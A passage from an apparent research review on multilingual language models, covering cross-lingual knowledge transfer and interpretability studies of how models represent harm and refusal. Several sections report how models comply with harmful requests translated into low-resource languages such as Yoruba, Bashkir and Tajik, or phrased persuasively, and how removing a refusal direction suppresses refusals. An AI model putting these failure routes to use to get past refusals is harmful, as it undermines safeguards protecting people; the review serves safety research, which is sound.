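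The academic scores may overstate how much knowledge carries over between languages. Chemistry is in textbooks everywhere, so a model could have learned much of it separately in French and in Japanese. Chua and colleagues mixed languages because of this possibility. Separate learning is less plausible for Wolof or Yoruba, which are also in the academic test.

Models still do slightly worse in languages other than English when the prompt contains all the necessary information. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) presented the same content to five models in different languages and asked questions about it. Scores were 0.078 lower than in English on average, and the gap tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources. The paper includes the caveat that this is a more limited finding than saying the models "do not understand" these languages.

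### Invented facts

Nobody outside the companies knows which facts a commercial model saw in which languages, and Wikipedia is only a rough guide. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, therefore trained models from scratch and added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. The researchers then fitted the equation

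accuracy in A = α + β_A × (texts in A) + β_B × (texts in B)

and calculated β_B / β_A, which is the value of a text in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. For example, if each Arabic text about Cultramive raises accuracy on Arabic questions by 0.02 points and each English text raises it by 0.001 points, an English text is worth 5% as much.

The actual figure, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% in a small English–Arabic model, 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a larger model with 7 billion parameters.

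This barrier can arise without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, so each token had a twin in the other copy and the two never appeared in the same text. The score was effectively zero (−2.6%), because the model learned English twice and did not connect the copies. When each token shared half of its starting representation with its twin, the score rose to 82.7%.

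This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that models share concepts such as "lemon" across languages. Part of the explanation may be that ordinary web text contains dictionaries, translations and pages that mix languages, while nothing linked the two copies of English. The models trained on those copies were also small and had far less training than commercial ones.

On the other hand, commercial models' scores may be too high, because a fact can appear in Japanese text without having a Japanese Wikipedia article. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) dealt with this problem by removing every Persian mention of the people and things in its questions from the training text. The model then scored 39.9% on carrying English facts over to Persian, compared with a floor of 26.0%, so some knowledge transferred, but not much.

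In these experiments the correct answer is the same in both languages, and the model has learned the fact in at least one of them. It remains unclear whether the model can retrieve the fact at all when prompted in the other language. Giving the model the name in its original spelling, as in the study of scripts, would help settle this.

### Questions whose answers depend on the country

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and paired each with an English translation. They had GPT-5.5 sort the questions by how the answer depends on place. These are the accuracy figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall:

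| Type of question | Example | Original language | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | Physical laws | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| Answer depends on the country | Speed limits | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| Widely documented local fact | Major historical events | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| Fact known mainly to locals | Traditional instruments | 75.2% | 63.3% |

Gemini does worse in English on every type of question. On questions with the same answer everywhere, its score drops by 5.6 points. A lack of local knowledge can't explain that drop, so poor translations are a likely cause (GPT-5.5 wrote them, and nobody checked them all). On facts known mainly to locals, the drop is 11.9 points. The additional 6.3 points suggest that some of this knowledge is easier to retrieve in the language the model learned it in, even when the alternative is English.

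Models may get questions about speed limits and similar topics wrong for a different reason. A question in Finnish is almost certainly about Finland, but its English translation may not mention the country. If a model then gives the American answer, the error comes from assuming the wrong country rather than from lacking the fact.

Most open models, by contrast, did better in English. On questions whose answer is the same everywhere, Llama 3.1 8B got 53.8% right in English but only 37.5% in the original languages, which suggests that it struggles with the languages themselves.

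The models also probably lack some facts altogether, and translation cannot fix those gaps. In the test, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of the questions about fixed local facts. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions.

### How well concepts line up

A fact connects several concepts, so it can fail to carry over between languages even if each concept does. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested the concepts themselves, using 4,397 nouns from matched dictionaries in seven languages. They recorded a model's activation for each noun and checked whether the activations form the same pattern in each language. Two patterns can match even if one is rotated relative to the other, like two copies of a map on a table. Peng and Søgaard therefore used 3,000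 known translation pairs to calculate the best rotation onto English, then checked whether each remaining noun, once rotated, was closest to its English translation.

Separate runs of the test covered abstract nouns, such as "happiness", and physical ones, such as "vehicle". The table gives the share of correct matches for two models with 13 billion parameters. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

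| Language | Llama 2, abstract | Llama 2, physical | mT0, abstract | mT0, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.5% | 50.1% | 59.9% | 46.8% |
| Finnish | 21.0% | 18.6% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Basque | 17.4% | 14.1% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| Thai | 2.2% | 1.9% | 34.4% | 28.6% |

Physical concepts align less well across languages than abstract ones. This is surprising, since an abstract concept like happiness arguably varies more from place to place than a physical one like a lizard. Peng and Søgaard attribute the difference to frequency: the abstract nouns appear on average about 104,000 times in the English Wikipedia, compared with 29,000 for the physical ones. But they did not control for frequency. Comparing equally common abstract and physical nouns would show whether it explains the whole difference.

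A failed match does not mean that a concept is missing. The model may represent a Thai noun well, but in a position that a single rotation can't match to English. Some of the pairs are also questionable. The French noun for "purchase" in the data is "emplette", a slightly old-fashioned word for everyday shopping, and the Japanese for "lizard" is a transliteration of the English word instead of the usual "tokage". A good model should not place these words exactly where their English partners are. Native speakers could identify such pairs. For the rest, researchers could insert the Thai activation into an English prompt and check whether the model produces the right word, which would show whether the concept is there.

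### Values in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task with no single right answer, such as giving feedback or advice. The sample covered three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude labelled which of 339 values each response expressed, and Anthropic condensed the labels into four scales based on which values tend to occur together. The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

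| Scale | Where Claude leaned most each way |
|---|---|
| Warmth or rigor | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigor in English and Russian |
| Candor or execution | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |

Languages differed most on the first two scales. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

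The concept of rigor is not missing in Hindi, since the study measures only how often Claude leans towards it. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work less well in languages with less data, which would mean that Claude has the values but fails to apply them. It also suggests that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, and it is unsure how much of the variation is desirable.

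Some of the difference may come from how it was measured. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation left after the controls, and The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in Claude's labels. Polite language was one sign of warmth in Hindi, and Hindi grammar requires speakers to choose a level of politeness, so the same advice could look warmer in Hindi than in English.

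A better test would give Claude the same fatally flawed business plan in both languages and have native speakers read the replies. If the Hindi reply politely points out the flaw, Claude is probably following a norm, but if the reply omits it, the Hindi speaker is getting worse advice.

### Why no single verdict fits a whole model

Claude Opus 4.7 carries nearly all of its school mathematics from English into other languages, but loses about a quarter of its local facts when the language changes. This shows that the model has learned more than surface patterns of English, but that its knowledge is not fully shared across languages. Transfer varies just as much between languages. Llama 2 aligns most abstract French nouns with English but hardly any Thai ones, while mT0 aligns about a third of the Thai ones. Whether a model understands concepts across languages therefore depends on the concept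 and the language, and is usually a matter of degree.

Harm may not behave like a single concept. Recognising a threat takes general reasoning about people, which probably carries over fairly well between languages, but a model may have the knowledge needed to recognise a local slur only in the local language, or not at all.

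## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Studies of models' activations suggest that recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate computations. The refusal premise, that a model trained to refuse what it recognises as harmful will do so, may therefore not always hold.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few tokens after a user's request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these added tokens, using open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. The model has processed the whole request by both points, so a difference between the activations reflects what the model does with the request, not how much of it was available.

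Most requests can't show whether an activation reflects harm or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the exceptions. They checked whether each one lay closer to the harmful requests that the model refused or to the harmless ones that it answered:

| Exception | At the end of the request, closer to | At the last added token, closer to |
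|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the last token of the request, the model's activations are grouped by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, they are grouped by whether the model is about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses were also tested at neighbouring tokens, but only at the last token of the request were both grouped by harm in all the models.

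Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation in a LessWrong post also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The later activations might still reflect the model's judgement of harm, which can be wrong. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one would answer it, and the later activation would then resemble those of harmless requests. Sorting activations into groups cannot rule this out, so the team also ran a causal test.

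### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from activations at the last token added after it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0. In Llama 2, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1.

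Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone don't reveal what each direction represents. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". In this task, a model that recognises harm should give the agreeable answer, and the answer that sounds like a refusal means that the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the typical results with a cake and a bomb:

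| Input | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help making a cake | Answers | Refuses (added) | Refuses |
| Could a request to make a cake cause harm? | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
| Could a request to make a bomb cause harm? | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction also makes the model refuse to help with the cake, so it does not simply make the model more agreeable. Both effects make sense if the model now treats the cake as dangerous.

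Zhao and colleagues conclude from the cake question that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. But if this direction makes words like "no" more likely, the model would answer "No" whatever its judgment. The bomb question is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have left it at "Certainly".

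A commenter on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* points out that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question. The research team replies that the name "refusal direction" is "mainly a functional description", and that the direction may work shallowly, by producing the words that models use to refuse. The team leaves open whether models also represent the more general idea of declining to answer.

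The harmfulness signal can also be present when a model complies. Zhao and colleagues used the signal to build a detector, which they tested on harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered because of their persuasive wording. The detector identified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. It was also good at recognising harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, so it was not simply calling everything harmful.

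These cases are counterexamples to the refusal premise, because the model's activations mark a request as harmful and the model answers it anyway. They don't show that this happens in Khmer. Persuasive wording might weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing, while a Khmer request might never produce a strong harm signal.

The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. This fits the suspicion that harm is not a single concept. A model might recognise different kinds of harm in different ways, any of which can trigger the same kind of refusal.

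### A refusal direction shared across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether models also refuse in the same way in different languages. They machine-translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and measured how often three open models answered them in each of the 14 languages. Google's Gemma-2-9B answered 0.4% of them in English and 56.6% in Yoruba. Its next highest rate was 7.9%, in Korean.

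Some of the Yoruba failures may come from translation. When the researchers translated the requests back into English, the Yoruba ones were the least similar in meaning to the originals, scoring 72 out of 100 compared with 91 for Dutch. But a few poor translations are unlikely to explain a gap of 56 percentage points.

To find a refusal direction in each language, the team first calculated a refusal score for every harmful request:

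refusal score = log(probability that the reply opens like a refusal) − log(probability of any other opening)

A reply that opens like a refusal typically begins with "I" in English and "Ich" in German. If the probability of such an opening is 80%, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.2), or about 1.4; at 20%, it is −1.4. The researchers discarded harmful requests with negative scores, keeping only those the model was inclined to refuse. They then computed the usual difference of averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at several of the tokens added after the request, and kept the difference that most influenced refusals.

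The resulting directions were roughly parallel across the languages the researchers examined. The match was clearest near the layer where refusal was easiest to influence, which was around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Adding the English direction to Gemma's activations reduced compliance to 0% in most languages and from about 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one.

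However, the results only count harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, so the drop in compliance doesn't show that Gemma got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba. It does show that Gemma can refuse many Yoruba requests it would otherwise answer, so a lack of any way to refuse in Yoruba can't explain those failures.

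### Poorly separated requests

If the direction for refusing is much the same in every language, something else must explain why refusals fail in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in some languages, which weakens the signal to refuse. In their plots, the harmful requests that models answered lie between the two groups.

The team measured this separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be its average distance from others in its own group and *b* its average distance from requests in the other group. The score is

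(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

averaged over all requests. It approaches 1 for tight groups that are far apart and 0 for groups that overlap heavily. The table compares these scores with how often each model answered harmful requests:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Separation | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance | Separation | Gemma-2-9B: compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
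| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Gemma's results fit the explanation well. Separation worsens steadily from English to Yoruba as compliance rises. Korean is an exception, with about the same separation as German but a compliance rate of 7.9%.

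The other two models do not follow this pattern. Both separate harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in any other language in the table except English, yet they answer most of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Llama separates them worst in German, where it answers only 3.5% of the harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues reply that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is not far from the harmless requests. For example, if *a* is 8 and *b* is 10 in German, the score is 0.2. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3 in Yoruba, the score is 0.33, even though the two groups are much closer together than in German.

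This reply is plausible, but it changes the explanation. In the made-up example, the Yoruba groups are easier to tell apart relative to their size. But the harmful requests lie close to the harmless ones, which could matter if the model refuses only beyond a fixed distance. The model would then recognise harm but register it too weakly to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues, who directly tested harm recognition in low-resource languages, call poor separation an "incomplete" explanation.

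The silhouette score is also an imprecise measure of whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. It uses distances between whole activations, so differences in topic or sentence length can lower it even if the two kinds of request differ clearly along one direction. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where a model identifies harm. Poor separation there could mean that the model didn't recognise the harm, or that it recognised the harm earlier but the information didn't reach the later stage.

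### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

Yoruba was the only language in the study that clearly has few resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the study on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Tajik, which is closely related to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet; and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Ivanova used an existing scale of language resources from 0 to 5 instead of web shares. Belarusian scores 3 on this scale, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1.

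| Language | Compliance | After adding the English direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | not applicable | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.065 |

The three languages rank in broadly the same order by separation as by the effect of the English direction. Both are much higher in Belarusian than in Bashkir or Tajik. Bashkir and Tajik don't quite fit the pattern, since Tajik has better separation but slightly more compliance both before and after the change, though their results are so close that their order means little.

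Ivanova describes the effect as partial in Bashkir and weakest in Tajik, which is true if it is measured by how much compliance remains. But compliance fell by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, about twice the 23-point drop in Belarusian, where there was less compliance to remove. As a share of the original compliance, the drop was 96% in Belarusian and 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik, close to the result for Yoruba in Gemma.

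The direction may work the same way in Tajik as in Belarusian but cause fewer refusals because the Tajik requests start further below the threshold for refusal. For example, suppose the model refuses when a request scores at least 5 along the direction, and the researcher adds 3 to every score. A Belarusian request that starts at 3 reaches 6, and the model refuses it. A Tajik request that starts at 1 reaches only 4, and the model answers it.

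The directions themselves seem to differ, however. Ivanova found that at layer 30, the layer used for English, only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a similarity of about −0.01. Bashkir matched English best at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at layers 20 to 25. Bashkir and Tajik therefore both have some signal related to refusal, but at different depths from English. A later layer that relies on the signal being present at layer 30 might not detect it.

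In both studies, removing the English direction generally made models less likely to refuse in other languages, but directions from languages where the model rarely refused had little reliable effect.

This supports a narrower claim than the title of Wang and colleagues' study might suggest. The title's "safety-aligned languages" are those in which the model already refuses harmful requests reliably. These languages share a refusal direction, and the Belarusian results suggest that a language with moderate failures shares it too. The evidence is much weaker for Bashkir and Tajik, the kinds of language that matter most for the argument from failed refusals.

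Part of the difference may come from how the directions are estimated. Ivanova followed the procedure of Wang and colleagues, which discards harmful requests that the model is unlikely to refuse. If a model answers 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, few may remain to average, and an average of a few unusual requests can point in almost any direction. Computing the English direction from an equally small number of requests would show how much this matters.

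Translation adds more uncertainty, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using non-native knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. The compliance rates count every reply that isn't a refusal, even useless ones. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 0.24, but a separate measure of successful attacks gave only 0.16. Ivanova tested only one model, so the layers at which the signals appear may be specific to it.

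### What a shared refusal direction shows

If a model refuses a Yoruba request after a refusal direction is added, this shows that it can decline in Yoruba, but not whether it had recognised that the request was harmful. Similarly, if smoke detectors in every room of a building share one alarm bell, pressing the test button in one room shows that the bell works, but not that the detector there can sense smoke.

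A refusal mechanism shared across languages is therefore compatible with the surface-pattern view. A list of suspicious English phrases could trigger this mechanism, just as a general concept of harm would. The mechanism would work in Yoruba if a researcher activated it, but Yoruba requests would not match the list.

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm, such as questions about a developer's hidden instructions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes work by Joad and colleagues, who computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding any of these directions made the models refuse about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they phrased the refusal. This suggests that a direction can produce refusals without representing harm. Other researchers have found several independent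 directions that affect refusal, so "the refusal direction" may be only one part of the mechanism.

The direction that Wang and colleagues found could still contain a concept of harm. They and Ivanova computed it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the filter kept harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse. The two sets of requests therefore differ both in harm and in how likely the model is to refuse them. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first for harm and the second for refusal. If the harmful requests averaged (4, 3) and the harmless ones (0, 0), the difference would be (4, 3), and calling it a refusal direction would hide its larger component, harm. Choosing the direction with the most influence on refusals doesn't separate the two, since recognising harm also influences refusals.

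Aziz and colleagues use almost the same calculation and call the result a harmfulness direction. Neither name settles what it measures.

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by choosing different tokens, but the choice of layer matters too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harm direction and a refusal direction from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, changing only the token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. Wang and colleagues found the closest match between languages around layer 12 of the same model. The languages may therefore share a mixture of harm and refusal at that layer, in which case Wang and colleagues' result would be some evidence for a shared concept of harm.

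A cleaner method keeps the request the same and changes only the reply. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) pairs each harmful request with one reply that refuses and one that complies, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of reply. The harmfulness of the request is the same on both sides, so it largely cancels out. But every refusal has the same wording, so the resulting direction may partly reflect that wording. Using varied refusals in several languages would reduce this problem.

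A researcher could also use the test with "Certainly" and "No" in Thai, asking a model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm and then adding the direction that Wang and colleagues computed from English. If the answer changed to "Certainly", the direction would contain something about harm that carries over to Thai. If the answer stayed at "No", the researcher could repeat the test with a request to make a bomb. A change from "Certainly" to "No" would suggest that the two languages mainly share a way of declining.

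## Whether models recognise harm in the languages where they fail to refuse

Adding a refusal direction can make a model decline a Yoruba request, but this doesn't show whether the model had recognised the harm. In a more direct test, researchers compute a harmfulness direction from languages in which refusals work, apply it unchanged to a language in which refusals fail, and check whether harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. Three teams published versions of this test between June and September 2026. They used some of the same models but reached conflicting conclusions.

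### Harmful requests still score higher

Aziz and colleagues put 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests to three models in each of 23 languages. The table shows how often the models refused the harmful ones:

| Model | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
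| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

By contrast, the models refused harmless requests more often in low-resource languages (about 10%) than in high-resource ones (about 1%). In a few cases, they refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. In Amharic, for example, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones.

The harmfulness direction, averaged over the ten high-resource languages, separated harmful from harmless prompts much better than the models' refusals did. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst low-resource cases. Some of the languages with a high AUROC had refusal rates below 25%. Removing this same direction nearly stopped the models from refusing in high-resource languages.

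In low-resource languages, harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in English or German.

### How a drop in scores can stop refusals

A model could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and still answer most of the harmful ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 2.5, and the scores for each type of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones average 0. In a low-resource language, the averages are 2 and −1.

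With these assumptions, the AUROC is

Φ(difference between the averages / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For the low-resource language, this is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98.

| Language and threshold | AUROC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2.5 | 0.998 | 93% | 0.6% |
| Low-resource, 2.5 | 0.98 | 31% | under 0.1% |
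| Low-resource, 0.5 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores the English refusal rate without improving the model's knowledge of the language at all.

Aziz and colleagues used the score to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The threshold from high-resource languages often worked poorly, especially for Qwen and Llama, but resetting it with one or two examples of each kind in the target language often helped. Using the same examples to compute a new direction usually worked less well. Resetting the threshold for a random direction also worked less well, so the improvement did not come from the threshold alone.

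To change the model's responses, the team added the harmfulness direction to the activations of requests that a classifier marked as harmful and removed it from the others. They used a somewhat more complex classifier, based on ten directions, with 32 examples each of harmful and harmless requests from the target language. In low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%.

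| Model | Harmful requests refused before | After | Remaining failures that the classifier had marked as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 50.3% |

The last column suggests that the models fail for different reasons. When Gemma still answered a harmful request, the classifier had usually missed the harm. Most of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered were ones that the classifier had caught and whose scores the researchers had already raised. In Amharic, the classifier marked 83.6% of the harmful requests as harmful, but Qwen still answered most of those. So low scores along this one direction can't fully explain Qwen's failures. Either an English request produces some other signal that an Amharic one lacks, or Qwen's later layers don't turn the raised score into a refusal in Amharic.

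The paper's title calls these action failures, "not representation failures". Its text claims more cautiously that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures, and the results support this version. They also count against Wang and colleagues' proposal that poor separation of harmful from harmless requests is the main cause.

### Easy and hard negatives

The harmless requests in this test came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for an assistant, such as requests for a recipe or a summary. Researchers call these easy negatives because they look nothing like requests for help with a crime, so a direction could separate the two groups by topic alone. Hard negatives are harmless requests worded much like harmful ones, and telling them apart takes a finer understanding of what the person wants.

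Suppose the low-resource language in the invented example also has hard negatives, which average 1.5. Harmful requests average 2, so the AUROC between them is only Φ(0.5/√2), or about 0.64. At the new threshold of 0.5, which seemed to work well without hard negatives, the model refuses 84% of these harmless requests. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 1.75, halfway between the averages, the model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 40% of hard negatives.

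Something similar happens with real models even in English. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca to compute harmfulness directions for five models. He then tested the directions on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and a similar form, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on an easier test to between 0.701 and 0.860. With thresholds chosen on the easier data, the directions caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

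Classifiers given only the words of a request, not a model's activations, scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the easier test, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a model has a concept of harm. These classifiers did little better than guessing on the matched pairs.

The models contained more information than the directions captured. Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs scored at least 0.980 on held-out pairs. But the word-only classifiers also improved, to about 0.95, when trained the same way, so even carefully matched pairs contain telltale wording.

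A direction trained on easy negatives might do badly on hard ones even in English. If it does badly on them in another language, such as Swahili, the cause may therefore be the direction rather than the language.

### Hard negatives in nine languages

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, largely avoided this problem by training a separate English probe for each kind of test. The easy test used AdvBench and Alpaca, and the hard test used XSTest, a set of English requests designed to reveal when models refuse too much. A small open translation model translated the requests into nine languages. The table shows the AUROC for some of them in Qwen2.5-7B and in Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed for multilingual use:

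| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The easy test reproduces the finding of Aziz and colleagues, with near-perfect scores even in Amharic. In the hard test, scores barely change in French but fall by about 0.2 in Swahili and Telugu. In Amharic, the probe's score on Qwen is within the margin of error of guessing.

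Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages, and that resetting a threshold may only use a weak remaining signal. As of early December 2026, Aziz and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. Their paper did test other harmful requests, including some that native speakers wrote about religious and political sensitivities in Indonesia. The classifier missed only about 5% of these. But the harmless requests in that test were still ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't answer the objection.

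### What changed between the easy and the hard test

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the 250 safe requests in *XSTest* to share vocabulary with unsafe ones, then made small edits to them to produce 200 unsafe requests for contrast. In one pair, the safe request is about killing "a Python process" (stopping a computer program) and the unsafe one is about killing a person.

Balani and Panda wrongly describe the 200 contrasts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". The mistake is probably only in the description, because they treat those 200 as harmful and the other 250 as harmless, as the dataset does. If the 200 requests had been safe, the hard test would have compared two sets of safe requests and shown nothing about harm.

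The harmful requests also changed between the two tests, a more important point that the slip obscures. They come from AdvBench in the easy test and from XSTest in the hard one, although Balani and Panda describe a fixed pool. AdvBench requests are mostly blunt commands, while XSTest requests are short questions that may differ from a safe question by a single word.

In English, XSTest's safe requests are hard to tell from its unsafe requests but easy to tell from AdvBench's harmful ones. Schwarz's easier test paired the same 250 safe requests with harmful requests from AdvBench, and the AUROC was at least 0.996. Running that comparison in Swahili and Amharic would show whether the drop comes from the safe requests, the harmful ones or only the combination.

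The easy and hard tests also used different layers, because Balani and Panda chose the layer where each probe worked best in English. In Qwen, this was layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. The best layer for Amharic may be different. Reporting the hard test's results at every layer would show how much of the drop is due to this choice of layer.

Where the probe reads the activation is also a problem. Balani and Panda describe the probe as targeting harmfulness, but they used the last token of the whole prompt, including the tokens that chat software adds after the request. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that point mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and a late layer such as 23 may be especially close to that decision. Part of the drop in Amharic could therefore reflect the known difference in refusal rates between languages, not a failure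 to recognise harm. Repeating the test at the last token of the request itself would help to distinguish these explanations.

Finally, the English probe may have learned patterns specific to XSTest. Many of XSTest's safe requests mention video games, historical events or fictional characters. A probe that treats the name of a game as a sign of safety would do very well in English. It would fail in Amharic if Qwen didn't recognise the name in Amharic script, even if Qwen understood which requests were harmful.

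### Translation errors

The drop could also come from bad translations. To check, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of characters two texts share. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, resource tier still correlated with the size of the drop at about 0.70 in both models after they accounted for chrF.

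This makes it less likely that generally poor translation explains the result. But chrF measures whole sentences, and the contrasts in XSTest can depend on one word. One of XSTest's safe questions is "Where can I buy a can of coke?" If this came back from translation as a question about a can of cocaine, the harmless request would have become a harmful one, but it would still score about 85 by the standard formula, higher than the average for any of the nine languages. Translating back can also hide an error. If the translator picks the word for the fuel called coke and then translates it back as "coke", the score is 100.

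Suppose that Qwen could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but that translation errors made a share *s* of the harmful requests look harmless and the same share of the harmless ones look harmful. The AUROC would then be 1 − *s*. Errors would have to affect about 21% of the requests to produce the Swahili result of 0.786, and about 44% to produce the Amharic result of 0.561.

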